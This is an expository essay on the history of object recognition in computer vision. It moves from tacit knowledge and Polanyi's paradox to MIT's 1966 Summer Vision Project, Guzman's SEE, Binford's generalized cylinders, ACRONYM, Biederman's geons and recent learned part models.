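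The rule also leaves out the part of the skill that takes longest to learn. Sexers estimated that they needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy but two to six years to reach their maximum of about 99.4%. They spent much of that extra time learning rare types in which the usual difference isn't apparent. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error. A sexer would have lost $8 per thousand birds at 95% accuracy and earned $7.84 at 99.4%. A short rule that covers the common cases can therefore be true and useful but not accurate enough for the job.

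The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can teach chick sexing in words. Hatcheries had taught it by having trainees sort live birds and experts check the results, and none of the five professionals recalled seeing a simple diagram. They had learned without an explicit rule, but that doesn't show that no rule could be given.

The sheet worked because its readers already knew what a lobe was and could tell round from pointed, so they needed to learn only where to look and which difference mattered. Biederman and Shiffrar chose the difference to suit human vision. A convex outline looks convex from almost any angle, and people notice such contrasts quickly, but they judge lengths and degrees of curvature slowly and inaccurately.

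A computer given the same sheet would need definitions of the part words, and those definitions would use more part words, which was the problem with defining "leg". "Convex" is easier because it has a mathematical definition. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a program could check this if it had the bead's outline. But the photograph contains only brightness values, and finding the outline of a tiny bead among folds of skin is itself a recognition problem. Telling a person how to recognise something can therefore be much easier than telling a computer.

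### From Polanyi to programming

Economists use the term "Polanyi's paradox" for a limit on automation. As Autor (2014) describes it in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, engineers can't program a computer to simulate a process that neither they nor other scientists explicitly understand. Bookkeeping is easy to automate because it follows rules that an accountant can write down. Many people can easily identify a bird from a fleeting glimpse or break an egg over the edge of a bowl, but they don't know the rules they are following.

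Autor uses the paradox to help explain why clerical and production jobs declined in the United States while both professional and low-paid service jobs grew. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. This pattern fits his account, but he also names other causes, including trade and the decline of unions. It is therefore at best indirect evidence about what people can put into words.

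Autor's example from vision is a chair. As with "leg", a strict rule (legs, arms, a seat and a back) excludes some real chairs, such as stools, and a looser one lets in tables. A child makes few such mistakes, but nobody can say what the child knows that the rule leaves out. Autor suggests that arithmetic is different because people invented it, like logic, as an explicit method, whereas they evolved the ability to see. On this view, writing down how people see means reverse-engineering something nobody designed.

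Autor describes two ways around the paradox. One is to simplify the surroundings until rules suffice. The other is machine learning, which infers from examples what programmers can't state. In 2014 he found the results of machine learning inconsistent, and he doubted that a program could learn from images alone that a chair is made for sitting on. He also listed writing a persuasive paragraph among the tasks that resisted computers. Lowney notes that machines have since learned to use language and drive cars. Autor's caution about machine learning is now out of date, but his explanation still fits, because the advances came from training and not from programmers writing down the rules.

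The success of training has led to the opposite complaint, that engineers now use it even where people could tell a system what to do. Kambhampati, in a column for *Communications of the ACM*, calls this "Polanyi's revenge". He describes companies that turn their standard operating procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures from the data. A new employee who refused to be told the procedures and inferred them from colleagues' behaviour instead would be very inefficient. He also mentions researchers who trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although the puzzle has simple rules.

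Kambhampati doesn't extend the complaint to all perception. He says that insisting on explicit knowledge was fruitless for tasks such as face recognition, and that progress came once labelled data became plentiful. But one of his examples shows that explicit knowledge can matter in a perceptual task. Surgical ink marks on the skin next to harmless moles misled a commercially approved program for detecting melanoma. A dermatologist may be unable to say everything that makes a mole look malignant, but can say that ink is not a symptom. Building such advice into a trained system is harder than giving it to a colleague. Kambhampati concedes that nobody has a fully principled way to combine explicit knowledge with learning.

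### Rules that nobody has stated yet

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people have not put into words from knowledge that they cannot put into words. In Lowney's summary of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), relational tacit knowledge is skill that experts pass on through apprenticeship but that further inquiry could spell out. The rule about convex beads seems to belong here. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, as in riding a bicycle. Collins thinks science could in principle describe this too, even if no cyclist could ride by the description. Collective tacit knowledge, which depends on living in a society, is the only kind that no one has yet been able to state explicitly. His example is a martial artist who could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat. The shared practice, rather than anything about the body, makes this an improper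 move.

On this scheme, recognising a human figure is probably mostly somatic, since the eyes and brain do it without our knowing how. Deciding whether somebody pushing a scooter counts as a pedestrian also depends on traffic law and custom. Collins would then say that much of the knowledge behind "pedestrian" can, in principle, be told.

Collins argues, controversially, that if a machine can perform a task, the process must be explicable, because people can break the machine into parts and state how they work together. Lowney objects that a neural network's intermediate layers can be too tangled for its programmers to follow, so building the machine doesn't give them a usable account of the skill. Much of this dispute comes from the word "explicit", which can mean either written down, as a trained network's weights are, or understandable to people.

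Collins also classed driving in traffic as collective knowledge and argued that computers would never do it. Self-driving cars now do, which is a reason to be cautious about declaring any skill permanently beyond computers.

The inference from "people cannot state the rule" to "no rule can be written" also fails for a simpler reason. People may be unable to explain their own skill even if someone could write a rule for it. Even Autor assumes that there are rules, which people "tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand".

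The person who finds a rule doesn't have to have the skill. Farmers kept chickens for centuries without knowing how to sex a day-old chick, until Japanese researchers found a visible difference in the late 1920s. Carlson could point to the right spot in a photograph, and two psychologists who had never sexed a chick then worked out the contrast in shape. A rule for a computer doesn't have to match human practice either. The coin-sorting vending machine uses size and mass rather than appearance.

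A rule that people can state may still be wrong. Most of the untrained participants in the chick experiment seem to have guessed that a prominent bead meant a male. This rule was easy to state and helped a little, but it failed when a female's bead was large or a male's was small.

People can't explain how they recognise pedestrians, which is some evidence that a good rule would be hard to find. Programmers can't use the easiest method, which is to ask people for the rule, so they have to propose one, run it on images and see where it fails.

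## What did MIT's 1966 vision project attempt?

In 1966, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to write rules for recognising objects in a camera's pictures. The mathematician Seymour Papert described the plan in a memo dated July 7, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966). He explained that the group wanted its summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system", and had chosen this task partly because individuals could work on separate pieces of it.

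The memo sets three goals. The first is to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", which Papert calls figure-ground analysis. The second is to describe the shape and surface of each region. Papert thought the first two were inseparable in practice, because a program can't tell objects from background without analysing shapes and surfaces. The third is to name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

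In July, the programs were to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a uniform background. Each face would have its own uniform colour or texture. In August, the group would move on to objects of the same shapes with more complicated surfaces and backgrounds, including a cigarette packet with writing on it and a cylindrical battery, and then to tools and cups. The July conditions remove much of what makes pedestrians difficult to recognise, since no object hides part of another and the background has no clutter.

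### From brightness to rules

Papert divided the system into ten parts and named the people responsible for each. The camera measured brightness through colour filters, which gave three numbers for each point. Michael Speciner, working with Bill Gosper, was to write functions of these numbers, such as their ratios. Ratios are useful because they stay the same when a shadow halves all three numbers, for example from 120, 80 and 40 to 60, 40 and 20. Another program would choose the functions that suited the scene.

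Gerald Sussman's program would then find connected regions with "constant" surface properties, while Leslie Lamport's would keep track of which parts of the picture it had covered. Each region would get a property list with details such as its size, boundary points and neighbours. Further programs would trace the boundary more finely and work out which stretches were straight, convex or smooth.

Each rule for interpreting the picture had a pattern and an action. The program would compare the pattern with a region's property list, and the action could then change the list. For example, a pattern might match any region that touches all four sides of the picture, and the action might add "likely background" to that region's list. Papert chose this form because it made adding rules easy. To identify an object, the program would use a description of the object as the pattern.

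The plan involved no training on labelled pictures. People would write the features, the rules and the thresholds.

### A cylinder in two lines

The memo gives one description of an object, which covers the faces of a cylinder:

- Face 1 is convex and smooth.
- Face 2 has four segments, which are a line, a smooth convex curve, a line and a smooth concave curve. The two lines are parallel, and so are the two curves.

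This fits a tin on a table, seen from slightly above. The lid looks like an oval, which is face 1. The side has two straight edges, a bottom edge that bulges outwards, and a top edge where the lid cuts into it.

The words in this description can be turned into calculations, unlike "leg" and "torso" in Salay and Czarnecki's formula for a pedestrian. Given a region's boundary as an ordered list of points, a program can test whether a stretch of it is straight or bends outwards. The boundary is computed from the region, and the region from the three brightness values at each point. The description can therefore be defined entirely in terms of numbers from the camera, as long as somebody chooses the tolerances.

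The description still doesn't fit every view of a cylinder. From directly above, the tin shows only its lid, which has the same outline as a ball. From exactly side-on, it looks like a rectangle, and so can a brick. A paper cup that narrows towards the bottom fails the test for parallel lines.

The August objects cause more problems. If a battery has three coloured bands, each band is a separate region bounded by a line, a convex curve, a line and a concave curve, so the program would find one lid and three sides. A new rule could join bands of equal width, but it would also treat a stack of three tins as a single cylinder.

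Finding the regions also depends on what "constant" means. Suppose the brightness of a white cylinder falls by 5 from one pixel to the next as its surface curves away from the lamp, while two faces of a white brick differ by 4. A program that lets neighbouring pixels in a region differ by up to 5 keeps the cylinder whole but merges the faces of the brick. If the limit is 3, it separates the faces but cuts the cylinder into strips one pixel wide. In the July target, each face had a distinct colour or texture, which avoided the brick problem.

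### The story of the summer project

Most people know the project from a story in which its leaders badly underestimated vision. In the version told in *Tasks*, an xkcd web comic, Marvin Minsky, who co-directed the group's work with Papert, asked a couple of undergraduates to spend a summer programming a computer to identify objects with a camera. He expected them to finish in that time, but people were still working on it half a century later.

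Some of this is true. The project was meant for one summer, its final goal was to name objects, and its coordinator, Sussman, was a 19-year-old undergraduate who also had a share in four of the ten parts. But Papert wrote the memo, which doesn't mention Minsky and names eleven people. The staff lists of Project MAC, the group's parent computing programme at MIT, include Lamport, Gosper and William Henneman as research staff and Adolfo Guzman as a research assistant, so the project was not just a student exercise.

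The memo also asks for part of a system that would recognise a limited set of objects, not a solution to vision in general. The computer scientist Matthew Turk made this point in *50 years of computer vision* (2016), an email for the project's fiftieth anniversary. He recalled Minsky telling a class that the group had not been so naive, and that it had put Sussman in charge to bring in fresh eyes. This is Turk's recollection of what Minsky remembered, so it is weak evidence about anyone's motives, but the memo's wording supports the point about scope.

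Researchers at MIT were working on computer vision before the 1966 project. Turk considers Larry Roberts's 1963 MIT thesis, on how machines can perceive three-dimensional solids, a better candidate for the birth of the field. Project MAC's report for the year before the summer project lists experiments in vision and manipulation, and a program called POLYBRICK for recognising box-like shapes.

The story is right about the optimism, though. The timetable allowed about two months to get from plain bricks to tools and cups.

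### Programs that stacked blocks

*Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, October 1966) documents the programs Lamport wrote for the project, which started from a square array of values describing a scene. In a later note, he says he can't remember the document and calls it "of no technical interest". It covers only his share of the work, so we can't tell from it whether the whole system met its July target.

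The group's first programs that used vision to build block towers date from 1965–66, according to *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973), a request to the United States Defense Department's research agency. The blocks had to be well lit, and none could hide another.

By spring 1968 the group could demonstrate a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm. According to Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968), the system recognised blocks of various sizes and shapes, found their positions on a table and stacked them without step-by-step instructions. It could build the tallest tower possible from the blocks it had, or sort them by size. The article gives no failure rate. Minsky told the magazine that he did not like to predict how far artificial intelligence could go with the ideas then available. That is more cautious than the story makes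 him sound, but he said it two years after the summer project.

Researchers concentrated on stacking blocks because programs were best at analysing images of such simple objects (Nilsson, 2013, *"Hand-Eye" Research*). Success with blocks is therefore a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on cups, let alone people.

### Which regions belong to the same object?

Guzman, one of the three people whom Papert had assigned to object identification, wrote a program called SEE that dealt with part of the memo's first goal. It takes a scene already divided into lines and regions, and groups the regions into solid bodies without naming them. An earlier report appended to Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, describes its main rules, which concern the points where lines meet:

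- At a fork, three lines meet like the arms of a Y. This is usually a corner where three faces of one object meet, so SEE links all three regions.
- At an arrow, a shaft meets two lines that slope back on either side of it. This is usually an outer corner, so SEE links the two regions on either side of the shaft.
- At a T, one line ends against another. This usually means that one object disappears behind another, so SEE makes no link.

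When a cube shows three faces, the fork where they meet links each pair of faces once. Each of the fork's three edges ends in an arrow at the outline, which links the two faces beside that edge a second time. Every pair then has two links, so SEE groups the three faces as one body. Where two cubes touch, lines that meet by accident may create a false link between them. SEE first groups regions that share at least two links, then discards any single link between two groups.

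The method works well on some quite complicated scenes. In an example from Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), SEE correctly grouped 13 regions into four blocks, three of which formed a bridge with the fourth lying across it. SEE used only rules about corners and had no description of a block.

But the rules are guesses about what usually causes a pattern of lines. The assumption about forks fails at hollow corners, for example, where the three regions may belong to different objects. Minsky and Papert added that any picture with n regions could in principle show n separate objects, so they wanted an answer that made sense in everyday situations. They also criticised SEE because it couldn't use knowledge of common shapes when its first answer looked implausible.

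### What counts as an edge?

Some visual properties do have complete definitions. In their 1971 report, Minsky and Papert define a black-and-white picture as made only of separate, solid rectangles if every very small patch is uniform, contains a simple edge or contains a right-angled corner. A program can check this directly, so the definition can be used as a classifier as it stands.

However, any single patch can make the answer "no", so one speck of dirt on the picture is enough to reject it. Their looser description of the letter A consists of two lines "of comparable length" that meet at an acute angle, with a third line joining them near their middles. Even this description can't settle every case, because people read some badly drawn letters as A in one word and H in another.

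Getting clean lines from a camera image proved much harder than reasoning about them. Arnold Griffith, a member of the group, measured brightness along lines of 1,000 points across a picture of three dull white cubes. He found the outer edges and a crack between two cubes, but also a highlight along an edge, a reflection of one cube in another, shadow boundaries and a spot of dirt. Some real edges between faces of the same colour gave only a weak signal. A threshold on the change in brightness would therefore accept some shadows and miss some edges.

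In 1969, Minsky and Papert called most past attempts at analysing scenes "rather fruitless" and blamed the order in which programs did the work. Programs typically removed noise, strengthened features such as edges, extracted them, grouped them into objects and finally identified the objects. Mistakes at each stage carried over to the next. If each of the five stages were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

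Their remedy was to let the later stages guide the earlier ones. A program that has found most of a block can predict where a missing edge should be and search there. It then checks tens of possible lines instead of thousands, and can accept fainter evidence for each. Griffith already had a complete system that worked this way.

### Beyond blocks

Members of the group also studied other objects. In 1969 Berthold Horn had a program that could reconstruct the surface of a sphere from its shading if the sphere was uniformly coloured and the light came from a compact source. Lawrence Krakauer was developing a system that would use highlights to tell shiny surfaces from dull ones in scenes such as a bowl of fruit.

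The 1966 project had scheduled ordinary cups for that August, but in 1973 Minsky and Papert reported that their main vision system could still deal only with objects with uniform flat faces, such as blocks, wedges and pyramids. They called it the most powerful system of its kind in the world within that narrow field, though they were asking for money at the time. One researcher was studying how to describe "simple" objects such as bottles and cups. Another, Robert Woodham, planned a robot that would pour coffee, and proposed to start with flat-faced cups and pots.

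Minsky and Papert also wrote that years of work had shown that no line-finder based on a single idea could work in realistic scenes. They wanted separate programs for shadows, cracks, reflections, highlights and faint edges. Even so, they said they would be surprised if any of their new goals took as much as three years. These goals included making coffee and finding and replacing a faulty part on a circuit board.

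### Explaining the slow progress

Slow computers only partly explain the group's difficulties. They did limit what the group could try, since the most sensitive ways of finding edges took a lot of computing time. But in 1969 Minsky and Papert saw little to gain from fast parallel hardware for the early stages, because the later stages took about as long. Even if the early stages had taken no time, the whole analysis would have run only about twice as fast. The group also had no program that could have recognised cups if run on a faster machine.

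Computers were a more serious obstacle to learning from examples. The group's machine had 2^18 words of fast memory, each 36 bits long. At four brightness values per word, that memory could hold 128 of the 64-by-128-pixel windows used for pedestrian detection, with no room left for a program. Discs and tapes could store more, but training on many thousands of pictures would have been very slow.

The first camera, an ordinary television tube, was also too noisy, so the group replaced it with an image dissector, which could measure a point more precisely by taking longer over it. The new camera covered a brightness range of 4,096 to 1 and could distinguish differences of one part in 64. Its measurements were cleaner, but a program could still mistake a shadow boundary for the edge of an object, because a shadow boundary is a real change in brightness. Minsky and Papert also pointed out that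 people are good at understanding a single photograph, so a flat picture can contain enough information for someone who knows how to use it.

The group lacked labelled pictures partly by choice. In 1971, Minsky and Papert explained that they had avoided experiments with learning systems that seemed theoretically unsound. They thought the real problem was how to build good descriptions, and that learning would follow once they understood this. By 1971 they were ready to begin experiments with learning, and their colleague Patrick Winston had written a program that learned descriptions of block structures from examples.

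Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were sceptical of simple trainable networks because they had proved that some could not recognise whether a figure was all in one piece unless their features covered more of the picture as pictures got larger. They admitted that almost nothing was known about networks in which one layer of weighted sums and thresholds feeds another, but believed that these could do little more. This was a damaging guess, since much larger layered networks later became the standard way to recognise objects, although nobody could have trained such networks on the group's computer.

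Minsky and Papert blamed the order in which the stages of analysis ran, but they still assumed that people would write the rules. The group reorganised its programs to change that order, and four years later the main system was still limited to flat-faced objects, which suggests that the order was not the only problem. This doesn't show that hand-written rules could not work, because the group was still adding kinds of knowledge that the earlier programs had lacked.

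A single project can't separate these explanations. Testing whether hand-written rules were the main problem would have required training a classifier on the same scenes, with the same camera and computer, and comparing the results. The shortfall also doesn't prove that a good definition of a cup is impossible to write, since another group might have chosen better features. Success would have been more conclusive, because one reliable program built only from hand-written rules would have shown that recognising cups does not require learning.

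## Can objects be defined by their parts?

A structural description defines an object as named parts in stated relations. A table, for example, might be a flat slab resting on four upright posts. The description contains no pixel values, so it stays the same when the light changes or the table moves. People can read and correct it, and a program could apply it if it could find slabs and posts in an image. For about 25 years, many vision researchers hoped to define everyday objects this way.

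### Learning what an arch is

Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis presented a program that learned structural descriptions of toy-block constructions. Winston showed it an arch, in which two upright bricks supported a third. He then showed it the same bricks with the uprights pushed together, labeled as not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions, found the relation that had changed, and added the condition that the uprights must not touch. When the third brick lay on the ground, the program learned that the uprights must support it. It learned from an arch with a wedge on top that the top piece need not be a brick.

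Winston's program could learn the concept of an arch from a few examples because some were "near misses", which each differed from an arch in one important respect. But the program could only detect differences that it had terms to describe. Winston had supplied the terms "brick", "wedge", "supports" and "touches" himself, along with the procedures for identifying them in a line drawing.

In *Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects* (1985), Connell and Brady adapted another of Winston's programs to learn from images of two-dimensional shapes. Their system could learn from positive examples alone and could learn concepts of the form "either this or that". It described every shape by its local symmetries, using a vocabulary Brady had designed. In both cases, people chose the features and the program learned how to combine them.

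### A formula for a forearm

Blocks were too limited a vocabulary for most objects. In 1971 Thomas Binford, who worked at Stanford, proposed the generalized cylinder, also known as a generalized cone. This is the solid that a flat shape sweeps out as it moves along a line. To define one, we need an axis, a cross-section and a sweeping rule that says how the cross-section changes along the way. A rough forearm, in centimetres, could be:

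- **Axis:** a straight line from the elbow (s = 0) to the wrist (s = 25).
- **Cross-section:** a circle at right angles to the axis.
- **Sweeping rule:** the radius is r(s) = 4.5 − 0.07s.

The surface then consists of the points (r(s) cos θ, r(s) sin θ, s), where θ runs from 0 to 2π. The radius shrinks from 4.5 cm at the elbow to 2.75 cm at the wrist, which gives circumferences of about 28 and 17 cm. An elliptical cross-section would make the wrist flatter, and a curved axis would make the forearm look something like a horn.

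This definition doesn't rely on words for further parts, but it describes points in space, and a camera records only brightness. Binford's students at first avoided this problem by measuring distances. In *Structured Descriptions of Complex Curved Objects for Recognition and Visual Memory*, Nevatia (1974) used a laser to find the positions of points on an object's surface. His program divided the object into generalized cones, recorded how they were connected, and looked for the best match among stored descriptions. It could recognise simple curved objects such as a hammer.

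In 1978 David Marr and Keith Nishihara arranged such parts in a hierarchy. At the top, a single cylinder gives the size and direction of a whole human body. One level down, it splits into a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. An arm splits into an upper and a lower arm, the lower arm into a forearm and a hand, and the hand into a palm and five fingers. Each part's position is relative to the part above it, so the description of a hand doesn't change when the person turns round. A joint can have a range of angles, so one description can cover both a straight arm and a bent one. A program could stop at the torso and limbs if the fingers were too far away to see.

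Marr and Nishihara illustrated the idea with animals made of pipe cleaners. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, questioned whether this was enough for recognition. Readers can pick out the giraffe on a page of labelled pipe-cleaner animals, but he doubted that they would recognise a pipe-cleaner desk. Pipe cleaners can represent legs and necks because these are roughly cylindrical, but most other parts are not.

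### Finding aircraft in aerial photographs

Rodney Brooks, another of Binford's students, wrote a program called ACRONYM that applied these ideas to ordinary images. By 1981 he had used it to find airliners in aerial photographs. It worked in four steps:

1. **Model.** A user describes an aircraft in a special modelling language, with generalized cylinders for the fuselage, wings and engines. According to *The role of models in automated scene analysis*, the parts form a tree with several levels of detail, so the program can look for the large pieces first and use the small ones to confirm the result.
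2. **Constraints.** The user gives limits for lengths, angles and numbers of parts instead of fixed values. One model can then cover all wide-bodied jets, and tighter limits pick out a particular type.
3. **Prediction.** As Brooks (1979), in *The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System*, explains, a set of rules works out what the object should look like in the image. A fuselage seen from above, for example, should appear as a "ribbon", a strip between two roughly parallel edges.
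4. **Matching.** The program finds ribbons in the photograph and pairs them with the predicted ones. Each pairing adds constraints on the aircraft and the camera, and the program drops any interpretation whose constraints contradict each other.

Suppose the camera points straight down from between 2,000 and 2,400 metres up, with a camera constant f of 4,000 pixels. A ribbon 120 pixels long must then be an object 60 to 72 metres long. This rules out a Lockheed L-1011, which is about 54 metres long. A Boeing 747, which is about 71 metres long, fits only if the camera was at least 2,367 metres up. At that height, the 747's 60-metre wingspan should cover about 100 pixels. If the wings in the image span only 80 pixels, the program can reject the 747 as well.

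ACRONYM had a readable definition of an aircraft and a method for applying it to a photograph, but generalized cones could not model complicated objects precisely. *Generic object recognition using multiple representations* points out that when the program failed to recognise a general class, it could not recognise any of the subclasses either. For example, if the limits for "wide-bodied jet" were slightly wrong, the program could miss a 747 even with a perfect description of one.

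Aircraft on a runway are also a favourable case, since they are rigid and have a few long parts that are easy to see from above. The United States government later funded a classified project, SCORPIUS, to use ACRONYM to find targets such as submarines. In his retrospective *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*, Mundy, who worked on such systems, infers that the results must have been encouraging because a successor project began in 1993. But the successor concentrated on detecting changes and building 3-D models, with less emphasis on recognition, which could equally mean that recognition had worked poorly.

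### Thirty-six simple solids

Biederman used parts to explain how people recognise objects. On his theory, we divide an object where its outline turns sharply inwards, such as where a handle meets a cup. We then match each piece to one of 36 simple solids, which he called geons. A geon is a generalized cylinder without exact measurements, and four choices define it:

- The cross-section has straight or curved edges.
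- The cross-section is as symmetrical as a square or circle, has only mirror symmetry like a rectangle, or is asymmetrical.
- The cross-section stays the same size, expands, or expands and then contracts.
- The axis is straight or curved.

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations, including a brick, a cylinder, a cone, a horn and a lemon. The forearm defined above and a lampshade both become a cone with its tip cut off.

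Biederman chose these contrasts because they usually survive a change of viewpoint. A straight line in an image nearly always comes from a straight edge in the world, since a curved edge looks straight only from an unusual angle. Much the same is true of smooth curves, symmetry, parallel edges and edges that meet at a point. He called these properties nonaccidental. But the length of an edge in the image changes as soon as the object turns. People also see such contrasts quickly, like the one between "round" and "pointy" beads in the example of the day-old chicks.

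Two geons can make many objects because they can fit together in different ways. Biederman multiplied the possibilities:

| Relation between two geons | Number of values |
|---|---|
| The first is larger, smaller or about the same size | 3 |
| The first is above, below or beside the second | 2.4 |
| They meet end to end or end to side | 2 |
| They meet at a long or short surface of the first | 2 |
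| They meet at a long or short surface of the second | 2 |

The 2.4 is three positions multiplied by 0.8, because he thought vertical order mattered for 80% of objects. Multiplying all the factors together gives 57.6, so two geons can form about 74,600 objects (36 × 36 × 57.6). Adding a third geon multiplies this by another 36 × 57.6, which gives about 154 million.

Biederman estimated generously that people know 30,000 kinds of object by shape. He allowed for 3,000 everyday classes, such as "lamp", with an average of ten easily distinguished types in each. A person would have to learn about 4.5 new kinds a day to know that many by age 18.

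The calculation counts some objects twice, because a cone on a brick is the same object as a brick under a cone, but halving the totals doesn't affect the argument much. A greater weakness is that different classes may not have different descriptions, even with 154 million possible. Most four-legged animals, for example, could share a few. Biederman assumed, on informal evidence, that real objects are spread fairly evenly over the possibilities. He had found that changing one geon or relation very rarely produces a recognisable object of another class. One exception is moving a cup's handle to the top, which produces a pail.

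### Recognising incomplete drawings

If two or three geons are enough to identify most objects, people should recognise drawings that leave out the rest. Biederman and his colleagues showed 48 people line drawings of 36 everyday objects for a tenth of a second each, followed by a pattern of random lines. When a drawing showed only three or four parts of an object that had six or nine, people still named it correctly almost 90% of the time. A nine-part aeroplane, for instance, could be reduced to its fuselage and two wings.

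Colour and texture also made little difference. In another set of experiments, people named colour photographs only 11 milliseconds faster on average than simple line drawings, and made slightly more mistakes with the photographs. Showing a banana in colour gave no special advantage, even though its colour is a useful clue.

A third experiment tested whether people need the parts to recognize an object. The researchers erased pieces of the lines in drawings of 35 objects in two ways. Some gaps were in the middle of a line, where viewers can easily fill them in. Others were at the inward corners between parts, placed so that the remaining lines seemed to join wrongly. For example, a cup's handle appeared to run smoothly into its rim.

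With the false joins, the median error rate was 100%. Even people who had seen the intact drawings beforehand and had five seconds to look were wrong more than 60% of the time. When the gaps were in the middle of lines, errors averaged 65% if people saw the drawings for a tenth of a second, but people were highly accurate with longer exposures.

The drawings with false joins might have been harder to recognize only because they were missing corners. To test this, the researchers erased 25%, 45% or 65% of the lines in 18 drawings, either at corners or in the middle of lines, without creating false joins. In the hardest condition, with 65% of the lines missing and a tenth of a second to look, the error rate was 54% when corners were missing and 31% when the middles of lines were missing. When people had three-quarters of a second, the error rate fell below 10% for both. Missing corners therefore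 slowed recognition but did not prevent it, whereas false joins did.

These results are good evidence that people use something like parts and find them at inward corners, but much weaker evidence for the geons themselves. Biederman acknowledges that none of the experiments tested his particular set of 36, or even whether the number of part types is limited. People also had a much easier task than a computer working from photographs, because an artist had already removed the shadows, surface markings and background from the drawings.

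### Does recognition depend on viewpoint?

The geon theory predicts that people will recognise an object about as easily from a new angle as from a familiar one, as long as the same geons are visible. Studies of familiar objects fit this prediction. People who named pictures of the same objects several times were no slower when the angle changed between rounds, and Biederman and a colleague also found no effect of viewing angle in four experiments with colour slides. But Biederman conceded that people might have stored a separate description of each familiar view, which would produce the same results.

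Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff argued in 1995 that people store several views of an object and compare a new image with the closest ones. In experiments with unfamiliar objects, people often became slower and less accurate as an object turned further from the views they had learned. Tarr and Bülthoff also thought the geon theory predicted recognition independent of viewpoint only under conditions that are often absent in daily life. Two cars, for example, usually have the same geons in the same arrangement, yet people can tell them apart.

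Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein replied that many of the experiments had used objects such as bent wires, which differ only in lengths and angles. The theory predicts difficulty with these because they have no distinctive geons. Everyday classes such as "cup" and "chair" usually differ in their geons, so Biederman and Gerhardstein regarded the conditions as normal for the kind of recognition the theory was meant to explain.

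Biederman and Bar (1999) tested this reply with pairs of novel objects. Some pairs differed in a nonaccidental property, such as whether an edge was straight or curved, and others in a measurement, such as how curved the edge was. People detected both kinds of difference equally well when the objects faced the same way, but rotation made differences in measurement much harder to detect and had little effect on nonaccidental ones. This supports the reply to Tarr and Bülthoff, but it also suggests that people need more than geons to tell apart objects with the same parts, so the two sides may largely have been describing different tasks.

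Computer scientists had their own version of the view-based approach, the aspect graph, which lists every distinct view of a shape. These lists quickly became unmanageable because the number of views can grow as fast as n⁹ for a solid with n flat faces, so doubling the number of faces can multiply the views by 512. Mundy gives the example of a golf ball, whose dimples create a vast number of distinct views, even though the differences between them don't affect whether it is a golf ball.

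### Finding the parts in a photograph

In real photographs, the main obstacle was finding the parts at all. Mundy attributes this to faint boundaries, backgrounds full of edges, and objects partly hidden behind complicated textures such as foliage.

Some edges of an object are invisible in an image. The brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the light and a line at right angles to the surface. If two faces of a white block are each turned 45° from the light, in opposite directions, both have 71% of the maximum brightness. The edge between them disappears from the image, so no edge detector can recover it. A program could infer the edge if it had already identified the block, but this method relies on the edges to identify the block.

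By the 1980s many researchers had given up on general classes and were modelling individual objects. Mundy and Dan Thompson, for instance, gave their program an exact 3-D model of an aircraft. The program matched pairs of corners in the model with pairs in the image, calculated the aircraft's position and orientation from each match, and looked for a result that many matches shared. It needed only a few good corners rather than a complete outline. In extensive tests, it detected aircraft at airfields with 99% accuracy.

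This is a success for hand-written definitions, but a limited one. Each type of aircraft needed its own detailed model, and the method worked best with plain backgrounds and little occlusion. When Mundy and Thompson required less agreement between matches, the program also reported aircraft that weren't there, partly because bright pavement produced edges that looked like wing edges. The model defined one rigid shape, and making it more precise would not have extended it to aircraft in general.

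Other researchers looked for geometric quantities that stay the same from every viewpoint, so that a program could recognise an object without a full model. These quantities exist for flat shapes and for some solids, such as vases with a circular cross-section. But several researchers independently proved that none exist for 3-D shapes in general. By 1995 the best systems could reliably recognise about half a dozen objects in moderately cluttered scenes.

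At about the same time, Shree Nayar's program SLAM did not use parts. It stored compressed versions of many pictures of each object, taken from different angles and in different light, and compared new images with them. In 1996 researchers tested it against MORSE, a program based on geometric quantities, on a set of vase-like objects. Neither was clearly better, and both did badly when much of an object was hidden. SLAM had the advantage of learning each object from pictures, so no one had to describe its shape. According to Mundy, this did much to set the direction of research for the next decade.

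### Classes with no fixed parts

Even with better edge detection, some things would have been hard to define by their parts. Biederman limited his theory to countable things, because substances such as water, sand and snow have no characteristic parts. Some classes of countable things also vary a great deal. He thought there might be 15 or more readily distinguishable types of lamp. His group also found that people needed much longer to recognise an unusual chair than a familiar one when they saw it without context.

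People are a difficult class too, because their parts move. Biederman considered giving each major pose its own description, or loosening the relations so that an arm need only be "joined" to the body. The first requires a long list of poses, and the second would also allow a figure with arms attached to its knees. Clothing adds variety. When Adolfo Guzman extended his work on blocks to line drawings of curved objects, he had to allow for many kinds of trouser leg, with and without creases.

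Conversely, different classes can have the same parts in the same arrangement. Biederman gives as examples the largest parts of Asian and African elephants, and of Buicks and Oldsmobiles. A mannequin also has the same geons as a person. Exact measurements would separate some of these pairs, but would bring back the dependence on viewpoint that geons were meant to avoid.

### Learned parts

Later researchers kept the idea of parts but stopped defining them by hand. Deformable part models, for example, learn from labelled photographs what each part looks like and where it tends to be.

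Two systems from 2025 learn to divide 3-D shapes into parts. SuperDec represents objects with superquadrics, a family of solids that includes ellipsoids and close approximations to boxes and cylinders. People still choose the formula for the solids, much as Binford did, but a trained neural network determines their number, sizes and positions for each object. PartField has no fixed set of solids. It learns to give similar numbers to points on the same part of a shape, then groups the points into parts. Its training data include parts labelled by people and image regions proposed by other software.

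So the parts are now mostly learned, although people may still choose the family of shapes. Both systems start from 3-D shapes, as Nevatia's did, so they don't have to find an object's surface in a single photograph.

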